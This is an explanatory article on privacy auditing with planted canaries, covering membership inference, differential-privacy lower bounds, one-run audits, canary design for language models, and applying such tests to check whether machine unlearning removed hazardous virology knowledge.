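# Privacy auditing with planted canaries as evidence that a hazardous capability was removed from an AI model

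## Canaries, unlearning and the question of proof

Privacy auditing tests how much a trained machine-learning model reveals about individual examples in its training data. Auditors often write distinctive records, called canaries, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. They then try to work out from the trained model which canaries were included. If their guesses are no better than chance, they have found no trace of the canaries in the model.

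Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to machine unlearning, a family of methods meant to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Interest in unlearning grew from about 2016 out of European privacy law and its "right to be forgotten", according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). More recently, its advocates have also proposed it as a safety measure to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Canaries planted among the dangerous documents may then seem a good way to check the removal, on the reasoning that if they have left no trace, perhaps the dangerous knowledge is gone too.

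### A developer asked for proof

Suppose a developer has trained a large language model on a broad range of text, including a good deal of virology. Its biosecurity staff identify the documents relevant to weapons, its engineers run an unlearning procedure, and the company announces that the model no longer has virology knowledge relevant to weapons. The company wants to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run and modify it. A government institute asks the company to prove that the knowledge is gone.

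The case is invented, but its parts resemble real events. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A company can block users only while the model runs on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the safety claim has to be about the model itself. Developers have sometimes justified open release by saying that they filtered the training data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

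The institute in the example cares about a hazardous capability, meaning a model's ability to give real help with a seriously harmful task. This is different from whether the model has retained a particular text. A model might lose every sentence of a paper and still reach its conclusions from textbooks, or it might recite a paragraph that helps nobody. Even specialised tests do not measure the whole capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes its virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. Research on capability removal often has to use stand-ins. The experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed knowledge of Spanish, or of Wikipedia's biology articles, from models too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capability.

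The developer's wording, "no longer holds", makes a stronger claim than "no longer tells" would. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents a method that deliberately keeps hazardous knowledge in the model and trains it to refuse unless the operator's software inserts a special marker. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns the effect of training data on the model, from suppression, which concerns the model's output. They note that most methods presented as unlearning for generative models are suppression. If the knowledge is only suppressed, the developer's statement is false, even though the model might never reveal that knowledge in any conversation the institute tries.

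Three kinds of test could provide evidence about that statement. In a canary test, auditors use the unlearned model to try to identify which planted examples it had trained on. In a hazard benchmark test, evaluators ask the model a fixed set of questions on dangerous subjects, such as the multiple-choice questions in WMDP, and compare its scores before and after unlearning. In a relearning attack, testers train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the lost performance comes back.

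### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The forget set is the documents whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The usual standard of success is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot have influenced that model's weights, so no standard for removing data could be better.

Exact unlearning fully meets the standard. The simplest method is to retrain the model without the deleted data, but this is extremely expensive for a frontier-sized model. A cheaper method is to split the original training into separate pieces and redo only the pieces that the deleted data affected, but developers have to set this up before training starts.

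Approximate unlearning modifies the finished model to bring it close to the retrained reference. An engineer may, for example, run training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model predicts those documents less well, or continue training on the retain set in the hope that what the model learned from the forget set fades. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, class both methods as heuristics because neither guarantees how close the result is to the reference. Our developer has almost certainly used a method of this kind.

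The reference model may still have some skill in virology, because nothing in its definition rules that out. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences as language models learn from text, with and without viral proteins in the data. They measured language modelling on held-out viral proteins, their "forget domain", meaning the class of inputs on which they want the model to do badly. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. But models trained without viral proteins still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.071, compared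 with 0.196 for the unfiltered models. Some of the skill therefore came from the retain set, the data left after filtering. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the rest, and at the largest size the computing cost about 80 dollars.

### Where canaries come from

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the planted canary in *The Secret Sharer* (2018, published at USENIX Security in 2019). They wanted to know whether text-prediction models memorise rare secrets, such as a card number in somebody's email, that don't help predict anyone else's text. Real secrets are awkward to study, so they planted invented ones in the training data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network of about 600,000 parameters on the result.

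They then computed the log-perplexity of the planted sentence and of every other sentence they might have planted, with one sentence for each nine-digit number. Log-perplexity is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence under the model's probabilities, so one bit less means the sentence is twice as likely. The planted sentence had the lowest log-perplexity of the billion, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest, which differed from it in a single digit, had 18.56 bits, making it about fifteen times less likely.

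To put such results on one scale they defined the exposure of a canary:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A canary that had no effect on the model has a random rank and a typical exposure of about 1. With a billion candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30. Carlini and colleagues measured exposure in Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion system for email, by planting canaries between one and 10,000 times in a billion training sequences. Canaries planted once showed negligible exposure. Those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, which made them roughly a thousand times likelier than an unplanted phrase, but this was still far too low for an attacker to extract them.

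The planted number is random, so the model can't infer it from grammar or general knowledge. If the model favours that number over others, it must have learned it from the planted sentence. Later auditors kept that principle and added the coin toss, which gives them a matching group of canaries that they wrote but did not plant.

The word "canary" has a second use in AI. Creators of benchmarks, the standard tests for models, often put a "canary string" in their files, a unique run of characters that lets model developers find the files and filter them out of training data. Privacy auditors, by contrast, plant canaries so that the model will train on them. The use of canary strings goes back to BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A recent example is *MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics benchmark in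 which every item carries such a string. The string works only if developers look for it, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, and the LessWrong post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string. Below, "canary" always means the auditor's kind.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing, from a model, whether a given example was in its training data. Suppose an auditor has written 20 canaries, and the coin tosses happened to put 10 in the training data and leave 10 out. She examines the model and calls each canary "in" or "out". She calls 8 of the 10 planted canaries "in", a true positive rate of 80%. She also wrongly calls 2 of the 10 left-out canaries "in", a false positive rate of 20%. In all, 16 of her 20 guesses are right.

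She might have been lucky. The null hypothesis, which the test is meant to rule out, is that the model holds no trace of the canaries and every guess is a coin toss. If that were true, she would get 16 or more right about 0.6% of the time. An auditor working at a 95% confidence level chooses a rule beforehand that would reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. With 20 canaries, the rule is to reject at 15 or more right answers, since chance alone yields 15 or more in 2.1% of cases and 14 or more in 5.8%. She therefore rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the model does hold a trace.

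Power is the probability that the test detects a trace of a given size when the trace is there. Suppose a fainter trace lets the auditor guess each canary correctly 60% of the time. With 20 canaries, she would reach the threshold of 15 correct guesses in only 13% of audits and report finding nothing in the other 87%. With 200 canaries, the threshold becomes 113, and she would detect the same trace about 86% of the time. Power is the first number for the institute in our example to ask about, because the developer hopes for a negative result, and a weak test can easily produce one even when a trace remains.

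### Differential privacy

Auditors usually express their findings in the terms of differential privacy, a guarantee about a randomised procedure such as the training of a model. It limits how far one person's data can shift the probability of any outcome. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

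Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that people often misread δ. When δ is zero, ε has a clear meaning, because seeing the model can multiply any observer's prior odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε.

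| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest chance of a right guess, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The observer learns almost nothing about the record at ε = 0.1. The guarantee still holds mathematically at ε = 8, but an attacker could then be right almost every time.

The definition also limits the auditor's true positive rate to at most e^ε times her false positive rate, plus δ. A true positive rate of 80% is four times a false positive rate of 20%, so ε must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39. With 20 canaries these rates are rough estimates, so a proper audit has to account for chance in the figure it reports.

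Differential privacy is designed not to hide general knowledge. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with a large American study, begun in 1952, that established the link between smoking and cancer. From that study, an insurer can infer that a chain smoker born in the 1980s has a high risk of lung cancer. This doesn't breach the smoker's privacy, because the study didn't include their data. A differentially private analysis would hide whether any one volunteer took part and still report that smoking causes cancer. The virology that worries the institute looks much more like the link between smoking and cancer than like a volunteer's record.

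### Three things called certification

"Proof" and "certified" have at least three meanings in this field, and the developer and the institute could easily talk past each other.

One is a mathematical proof about an algorithm. Certified unlearning applies the inequality above to two models, the unlearned one and one made without the forget set. For any set of outcomes, each model's probability of falling in it must be at most e^ε times the other's, plus δ. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give a typical proof in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*. They adjust the weights in one calculated step towards where retraining would have put them, and prove that the result lies within some distance Δ of the retrained weights. Then they add random noise with standard deviation (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) to mask the remaining difference. For δ = 0.00001 that is about 4.8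 times Δ at ε = 1, and 48 times Δ at ε = 0.1, so a strong guarantee requires a lot of noise. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning that training has a single best solution. This holds for simple statistical models but not for large neural networks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods whose guarantees don't require convexity.

Another kind of evidence is a statistical bound from a test. Kamath (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*, explains how such a bound relates to a proof. A proof gives an upper bound on ε, which guarantees that the leakage is no worse than stated. An audit gives a lower bound, ε_LB, which is the largest ε that the data rule out at the chosen confidence. If ε_LB is above the ε claimed in the proof, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If it is below, this audit has not refuted the claim, but the true ε may still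 be much higher.

The last is an institution's sign-off, where a regulator, standards body or safety institute decides to accept a claim. Such bodies can publish rules for judging the evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, has finalised guidelines for evaluating software vendors' differential privacy guarantees. The guidelines give advice on assessing claims and do not certify products. Sign-off adds authority and accountability, but no evidence beyond what the institution has examined.

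In the running case, a proof is probably out of reach because the developer used a heuristic method on a large language model. The institute would be signing off based on tests. If one of them is a canary audit that finds nothing, the recorded ε_LB will be at or near zero, and zero is a valid lower bound for any procedure, however much it leaks.

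## From canary guesses to a bound on privacy loss

The auditor with 20 canaries estimated a rough minimum of 1.39 for ε, but part of that figure may be due to luck. The audit lower bound, ε_LB, accounts for luck at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The method for calculating it depends on whether auditors can train the model many times or only once.

### Training the model many times

The most direct audit uses both of the datasets that differential privacy compares, here a training set with a single canary added and the same set without it. The auditor trains the model several hundred times on each, with fresh randomness each time, and then guesses from each finished model whether the canary was in its data. Her true positive rate is the share of with-canary models she guesses correctly, and her false positive rate is the share of without-canary models she guesses incorrectly.

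Researchers developed this kind of audit largely on DP-SGD, the standard method for training a neural network with differential privacy. Each step of ordinary training adjusts the weights slightly by combining a contribution, called a gradient, from each example in the current batch. DP-SGD clips each gradient to a maximum length, so no single example can move the weights far, and adds random noise to the total. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, recount how the audits grew stronger. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used worst-case "poisoning" examples as canaries. A year later, Nasr and colleagues varied what the auditor could see and showed that the proven guarantee for DP-SGD is tight, meaning it hardly overstates the leakage, when the auditor has all the access the proof assumes.

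To allow for chance, the auditor replaces each measured rate with a pessimistic limit. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which comes from exact binomial probabilities. The upper limit on the false positive rate, FPR_U, is the highest true rate at which she would still have a 2.5% chance of seeing as few false positives as she saw. The lower limit on the true positive rate, TPR_L, works the same way in the other direction. Both limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence. Since differential privacy keeps the true positive rate at or below e^ε times the false positive rate plus δ, rearranging gives

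ε_LB = ln((TPR_L − δ) / FPR_U)

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and a second version that swaps the roles of "in" and "out". The auditor reports the larger of the two results, or zero if both are negative.

The method needs many trainings, as an example with δ = 0 shows. If the auditor trains ten models with the canary and ten without, and again gets true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, the confidence limits are 44% and 56%. Their ratio is below one, so the bound is zero. With 500 models each way and the same rates, the limits tighten to 76.2% and 23.8%, and ε_LB is 1.16. Even if she makes no mistakes on all 1,000 models, FPR_U is 0.74% and ε_LB is 4.9, so a perfect attack on that many models cannot establish an ε of 5.

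Auditors still use these limits. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, chooses the decision threshold on one part of the data and calculates the limits on another. An auditor who chose the threshold that looked best on the final data would count some luck as evidence. The audit tests five canaries, so it splits its 5% error allowance into 1% for each.

Nobody can train a large language model a thousand times for an audit, so auditors planted many canaries in one training run and treated each as a separate trial. For some years they did this without a proof that it was sound. Xiang and colleagues point out that Clopper-Pearson limits assume independent trials. Guesses about canaries in the same model are not independent, because they all depend on the same weights and the same random noise.

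### Many coin tosses in one run

Steinke and colleagues supplied the missing proof. In their method, the auditor tosses a fair coin for each of m canaries to decide whether it goes into the training data, and the developer trains the model once. The auditor then gives every canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. If she sees only the final model, the score can be the negative of the model's loss on the canary, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts it. If she sees every training step, she can measure how far each update moved the model in the canary's direction and add up the results.

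She calls the highest-scoring canaries "in" and the lowest-scoring ones "out", and she may abstain on those in between. Abstaining can raise her bound considerably. If she guesses on all of 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right, her bound is about 0.3. If she guesses only on the 100 with the most extreme scores and gets 90 right, it is about 1.6. She should decide beforehand how many guesses to make. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result, and they acknowledge that, strictly, they should state a lower confidence for it. An extension of their theorem corrects for this choice.

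Let r be the number of guesses she makes and v the number she gets right. The theorem is simplest when δ is zero. If the training procedure is ε-differentially private, then

Pr[v or more right guesses] ≤ Pr[W ≥ v], where W ~ Binomial(r, p) and p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

In words, the auditor is no more likely to reach any given score than someone who makes r independent guesses, each with probability p of being right. At ε = 1, p is 73.1%, the earlier table's figure for the highest chance of guessing right when starting from even odds.

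The proof starts from the fair coin flip that decides whether each canary is included, which makes the odds that a given canary is in the data 1 to 1 before the auditor sees the model. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so they become at most e^ε to 1, which corresponds to a probability of p. The same limit applies to anything she calculates from the model, so no scoring method can raise the probability above p.

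Dependence between the guesses is harder to handle. Differential privacy holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, whatever the other records are, so the limit of p applies to one canary even if the auditor knows how all the other coins fell. Steinke and colleagues go through the guesses one at a time. Whatever happened on the earlier guesses, the next one is right with probability at most p, so the chance of a high score is no greater than the binomial figure, even when the guesses depend on each other.

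The theorem's bound cannot be improved when δ is zero, because randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, reaches it exactly. Applied here, randomised response would publish each coin toss truthfully with probability p and falsely otherwise.

To get the bound, the auditor uses the theorem to calculate, for each ε, the maximum probability of v or more correct guesses. She rejects every ε for which this probability is 5% or less, and ε_LB is the largest ε she rejects.

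A δ above zero complicates this, because it allows rare failures in which the output gives some coins away completely. Steinke and colleagues prove that the expected number of such free answers is at most 2mδ, but the free answers may come in clumps. With 1,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001, the expected number is at most 0.02. That leaves room for a 2% chance of one free answer, or a 0.2% chance of ten at once. The full theorem adds the worst case to the binomial probability:

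Pr[v or more right guesses] ≤ Pr[W ≥ v] + m · δ · α, where α is the largest value of (2/i) · Pr[v − i ≤ W < v] for any i from 1 to m

The second factor in α is the chance that the auditor falls short of v by at most i, so that i more correct answers would be enough to reach it. The added term grows with m, the total number of canaries, including those on which she abstains.

### The numbers for 100 guesses

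The table gives results for 100 guesses at 95% confidence, with δ = 0. The middle column shows the ε at which the average score would equal the observed score, with no allowance for luck.

| Right guesses out of 100 | ε with no allowance for luck | ε_LB |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| 100 | unlimited | 3.49 |

Tossing a coin for each guess would get 50 of the 100 right on average, and the auditor needs at least 59 right before the bound, ε_LB, rises above zero. With 100 canaries, the highest bound this method can give at this confidence is about 3.5, when every guess is right. The bound would be no higher even for a model that revealed all its training data, because a procedure with an ε of 4 would also let her get all 100 right about one time in six, which is too often to rule out.

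For larger audits, the ceiling is roughly ln(r/3), which is 5.8 for 1,000 guesses. Establishing an ε of 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all of them correct. Requiring higher confidence lowers the ceiling. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a ceiling of 2.99 for 100 guesses at 99% confidence and δ = 0.00001.

More guesses also raise the bound when some are wrong. At 90% accuracy, the bound is 1.63 with 100 guesses and 2.0 with 1,000. The auditor with 20 canaries and 16 right guesses, whose raw figure was 1.39, has an ε_LB of only 0.40.

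### Results on image models

Steinke and colleagues tested their audit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained image classifiers with DP-SGD at four levels of proven privacy and used 5,000 canaries. The auditor had "white-box" access, meaning she saw the weights after every step. She could also insert gradients of her own design as canaries instead of pictures. Each gradient acted on a single weight that no other canary affected.

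| Proven upper limit on ε | White-box ε_LB |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

For the last model, the true ε lies between 3.5 and 8. The audit reduced accuracy only slightly, as that model classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 78% for one trained without canaries.

A "black-box" auditor, who can insert only real images and see only the final model, gets much lower bounds. Panda and colleagues cite a black-box bound of about 1.3 from Steinke and colleagues, against a proven ε of 4, with 1,000 canaries making up all the training data. When Steinke and colleagues added ordinary training images, the bounds fell sharply. Adding more canaries didn't reliably raise the bounds, and they attribute this to the model lacking the capacity to memorise a very large number of canaries.

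Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, ran the black-box audit under more realistic conditions, with 1,000 canaries and 49,000 other images. At a proven ε of 8, the average bound was 0.29 with ordinary images as canaries and 0.31 with mislabelled ones. They then adjusted the canaries' pixels so that a model would predict them well only if it had trained on them, which raised the bound to 0.39. With the same canaries, a different one-run procedure, in which the auditor plants one canary from each pair and then guesses which one it was, gave a bound of 0.73.

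Steinke and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The proof behind the upper limit assumes an attacker who watches every step, so somebody who sees only the final model may learn much less. Alternatively, the attacks may be poor, and a better one would find more. An auditor can't tell from a low black-box number which explanation is true. A black-box auditor has only one loss value for each canary at the end of training, whereas a white-box auditor collects a little evidence at every step and adds it up.

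### Interference and other limits of a single run

Better attacks will not fully close the gap between a one-run audit's estimate of privacy loss and the true value. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025, NeurIPS) derives the highest accuracy that any guesser could achieve in such an audit. It illustrates the gap with simple procedures that provide no privacy, so their true ε is infinite, but that pass or nearly pass a one-run audit.

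One such procedure picks a record at random and publishes it. This destroys the privacy of the person concerned, but the auditor learns about only one canary among thousands, and she needs many correct guesses to prove anything. Another procedure publishes the entire dataset with a probability of, say, 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. In a single run she will probably see nothing, and her average accuracy is 50.5%. Any audit with few runs will probably miss a leak this rare.

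The most important obstacle for neural networks is interference, a term that *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* took from *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025). For example, a procedure might publish only whether the number of planted canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew every coin flip but one could work out the last with certainty. Differential privacy has to protect against that person, so ε is infinite. But the auditor's guesser isn't given any of the coin flips, so it does no better than chance.

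Similarly, when canaries resemble each other, training on one can improve the model's predictions on another that it never saw, as Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detectability without Interference*. The auditor then has a harder time telling which of the two was planted.

Canary gradients that each act on their own weight avoid the problem, but only a white-box auditor can use them. Even then, a one-run audit isn't tight. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and a proven ε of 2, and let the auditor make 100 guesses. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight. It rose to 0.62 with eight per weight, because the auditor had more extreme scores to choose from. Beyond a certain number of canaries per weight, interference outweighed that gain. They also proposed an adaptive version in which the auditor learns the true answer after each guess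 and can then account for the effects of canaries it already knows about. The resulting bound is still valid.

To reduce interference in the black-box setting, Dagréou and colleagues designed images that are easy to detect and that the network represents in unrelated ways. On CIFAR-10, they measured the share of planted canaries that the auditor recognised while wrongly flagging 5% of the canaries that were not planted. The rate was 5% for ordinary images, the same as random guessing, compared with 22% for mislabelled images and 31% for the new canaries. The canaries of Boglioni and colleagues reached 15% in the same test and took about 100 hours to make, while the new ones took just over one hour. Dagréou and colleagues still conclude that one-run audits remain weaker than those with many runs.

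Some of the gap between the bound and the true ε comes from the statistics, not the canaries. Steinke and colleagues demonstrate this with an idealised example in which 100,000 canaries do not interfere with each other. Each score is +1 or −1, depending on the coin, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001, but the best bound their theorem gives is 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Rare extreme scores determine ε in such a procedure, while most scores give little information about the coin.

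Newer methods recover part of this loss by using more information about the procedure. Xiang and colleagues describe privacy by the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives instead of a single ε, and they get tight bounds for common noise-adding procedures from one run. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the actual scores instead of reducing each to "in" or "out". They treat the scores of planted and unplanted canaries as two bell curves and calculate ε from the distance between them. On CIFAR-10 with white-box access and a proven ε of 8, their bound is about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 from the method of Steinke and colleagues. The higher bound is valid only if the scores follow those curves, whereas the theorem of Steinke and colleagues holds for any training procedure. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the scores do follow them for DP-SGD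 with specially built gradients, but this requires access that an outside auditor of a language model rarely has.

### Canaries for language models

The one-run theorem applies to language models unchanged, but for some time auditors had no canaries that worked well on them. Developers who tested their own models typically planted sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and found little memorisation. Yet other researchers extracted real training text from language models. Panda and colleagues explain the contradiction by the choice of examples, because people who extract data find whatever the model memorised most, while a random canary is not necessarily easy to memorise.

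Each canary consisted of a prefix, such as a sentence from the test data, followed by a secret, usually a single token. The auditor tries to choose a secret that the model would hardly ever produce unless it had trained on the canary. One option is to add a new token to the model's vocabulary and use it nowhere else. Since training adjusts a token's entry mainly when that token appears, a model trained on the new token behaves very differently from one that was not.

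When Qwen2.5-0.5B was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the auditor recognised 49.6% of the new canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of the earlier random canaries. The model saw each canary only about once.

Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning with DP-SGD at a proven ε of 4. They prepared 1,000 canaries, planted half and made 100 guesses from the final model's output probabilities. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence, averaged over four combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method.

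| How the auditor chose the secret | Average ε_LB |
|---|---|
| A new token that appears nowhere else | 0.97 |
| A pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 0.54 |
| A rare token | 0.49 |
| The token that the original model considered least likely | 0.23 |
| A random token | 0.09 |

All five rows describe the same kind of training with the same guarantee. An auditor using random canaries would have reported almost no leakage, while one using new tokens would have reported an ε of at least about 1.

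The result also depended on how training used the canaries. On one dataset, the bound was 0.91 when each canary appeared about ten times in training and zero when each appeared about once. The bound was also zero when the model learned to predict every token, as in pretraining, rather than only the secret. The highest bounds therefore come from conditions that favour the auditor, and a developer who plants each canary once in a large pretraining run should expect a much weaker signal.

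Another drawback of new tokens is that they don't look like anything a user would write. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are both unusual and plausible. They asked a language model to write emails like those an American energy company might have sent around 2000, and they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At a temperature of 0.8 the results read like normal office correspondence, but at 2 they begin as emails and drift into nonsense.

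The researchers planted 3,000 of these emails in a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron and held out another 3,000. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by training a small set of added weights. Each canary's score was the change in its log-probability between the original model and the fine-tuned one, which corrects for some texts being more predictable than others. With canaries generated at a temperature of 2 and repeated ten times each, the scores separated planted from unplanted canaries perfectly.

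Here too, the most random canaries were not the best. Sequences of random tokens performed poorly on the 12-billion-parameter model unless the researchers repeated them 30 times, apparently because the added weights had too little capacity to memorise them. In a smaller Gemma model, the best temperature rose with the number of added weights. Mitchell and colleagues also trained that smaller model with very little DP-SGD noise and planted each canary once. They set the threshold for worrying leakage at a true positive rate of 75% with a false positive rate of 25%. Only some of the high-temperature canaries crossed this threshold, and none of the older types did.

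Strong canaries can make the model slightly worse. In the fine-tuning data, 3,000 canary emails, each repeated ten times, replaced 6.4% of the total. High-temperature canaries repeated many times measurably raised the model's error on ordinary emails. Panda and colleagues also saw a small loss of quality with canaries that used new tokens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting fewer canaries in a production model, but the binomial bound would then be based on fewer guesses.

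### Why the coin tosses matter

Every calculation so far depends on choosing at random which canaries to plant. The false positive rate is meant to measure how often the auditor would call a canary "in" if the model had no trace of it. She measures it on the canaries she left out, which works only if training is the only difference between them and the planted ones. Some canaries are easier to predict than others, whatever the model trained on. With a fair coin toss for each canary, the easy ones are equally likely to land in either group, so they raise the true and false positive rates together and do not create a false signal.

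The binomial theorem also relies on the coin, because one step starts from odds of 1 to 1 that a canary was planted. Suppose a developer had planted 90 of 100 canaries and the auditor knew that number. She could guess "in" for all 100 without looking at the model and get 90 right, and the table above would still give an ε_LB of 1.63.

Membership tests on documents that were not randomly assigned have the same problem. Suppose the institute in the running example wants to know whether a model trained on a certain collection of virology papers. It has no canaries, so it compares the papers with others published after the model's training ended. Newer papers mention newer strains and methods, so a program could sort the two groups by vocabulary alone. If it sorted 100 papers without a mistake, the formula would return 3.49 even if the model had trained on none of them. The test could also miss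 real training. If the newer papers happened to be written in plainer language, the model might predict them just as well as the papers it trained on.

This problem has affected published research. Panda and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Duan and colleagues tried a range of membership tests on large language models and found most of them ineffective when the two groups of text were similar. Earlier studies had often reported success, which several groups have since traced mainly to differences between the texts compared. Panda and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing planted and unplanted canaries from the same distribution. They contrast their audit with Panoramia, a 2024 method that estimates leakage without retraining the model. Panoramia's developers state that its estimate is not a lower bound on ε.

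An auditor has to choose the canaries and toss the coins before the training she wants to audit, record the tosses, and hide that record from whoever makes the guesses. She cannot make up for a missing toss afterwards with better statistics. If the developer in the running example planted no canaries before training on its virology documents, the institute can no longer run a valid canary audit of that training. The developer could still plant some in a later round of fine-tuning, but the resulting bound would apply only to that round.

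## Canary tests applied to unlearning

In an ordinary canary audit, the auditor tries to work out which canaries a model trained on. After unlearning, she tries to tell whether the model learned and then unlearned an example or never saw it. If the unlearning worked, she should do no better than chance. This test has two main versions. In one, the auditor repeats the cycle of training and unlearning many times and converts her score into a bound on ε. In the other, she hides random noise in some training examples and looks for it in a single unlearned model.

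### What certified unlearning guarantees

Let A be a training algorithm, D the training data, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and produces a new model. In the definition that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use, U is (ε, δ)-certified if there is a reference algorithm R, which sees only the retain set, such that for every forget set D_f within D and every set S of possible models,

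Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R(D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] + δ

The first line limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than if the model had been trained without the forget set. The second line covers the opposite failure, in which the unlearned model does much worse on the forgotten text than a model never trained on it. Such poor performance also reveals that the text was in the original training data.

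R doesn't have to be ordinary retraining. If U discarded the model and output random weights, an R that did the same would match it exactly, and U would be certified at ε = 0. The definition therefore doesn't require the resulting model to be useful.

Basaran and colleagues use a variant that compares two outputs of the unlearning procedure U. In the first case, U removes D_f from a model trained on D. In the second, U receives a model trained only on D_r, with a request to delete nothing. U adds noise in both cases, so the training algorithm does not need to be random.

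### Why an ordinary privacy audit does not fit

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record. For a group of k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε when δ is zero. A training procedure with an ε of 0.1 could therefore have an ε of 450 for a group of 4,500 images. Certified unlearning holds for forget sets of any size, so a certified ε of 0.1 still applies when the developer deletes all 4,500 images together.

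An auditor who used the one-run theorem of Steinke and colleagues would test only a small part of what certified unlearning guarantees. The theorem limits the probability that each guess is right. Certified unlearning also limits the probability that the whole pattern of guesses is right, which is a far stricter condition. If the auditor made 100 guesses in one run and got them all right, the theorem would give an ε_LB of 3.49, while a bound that uses the guarantee for whole subsets would give about 32.

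The ε_LB values below measure the leakage from a whole forget set, where many small leaks can add up to a large value, so they are not comparable with those from the privacy audits described earlier.

### Guessing which half the model has forgotten

Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside a pool of training examples and divide it into m batches, which serve as the canaries. In each run, they pick half of the batches at random, train a model on the retain set plus that half, and then run the unlearning algorithm to remove that half. The auditor examines the unlearned model and makes r guesses, labeling r/2 batches as "trained on, then forgotten" and r/2 as "never trained on". She abstains on the rest. She then averages her number of correct guesses over several independent runs.

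The auditor can run the training and unlearning algorithms as often as she likes on data of her choice, and she knows the starting weights and the order in which training visits the data. She does not know the random split or the noise that the algorithms draw in each test run. She sees only the outputs of the unlearned model, not those of the model before unlearning. Few outside attackers would know this much, but the proofs for the two certified methods in the study hold even against this auditor, so the test is no stricter than their guarantees. The audit also assumes that the developer runs the same procedure in the test as on the real forget set.

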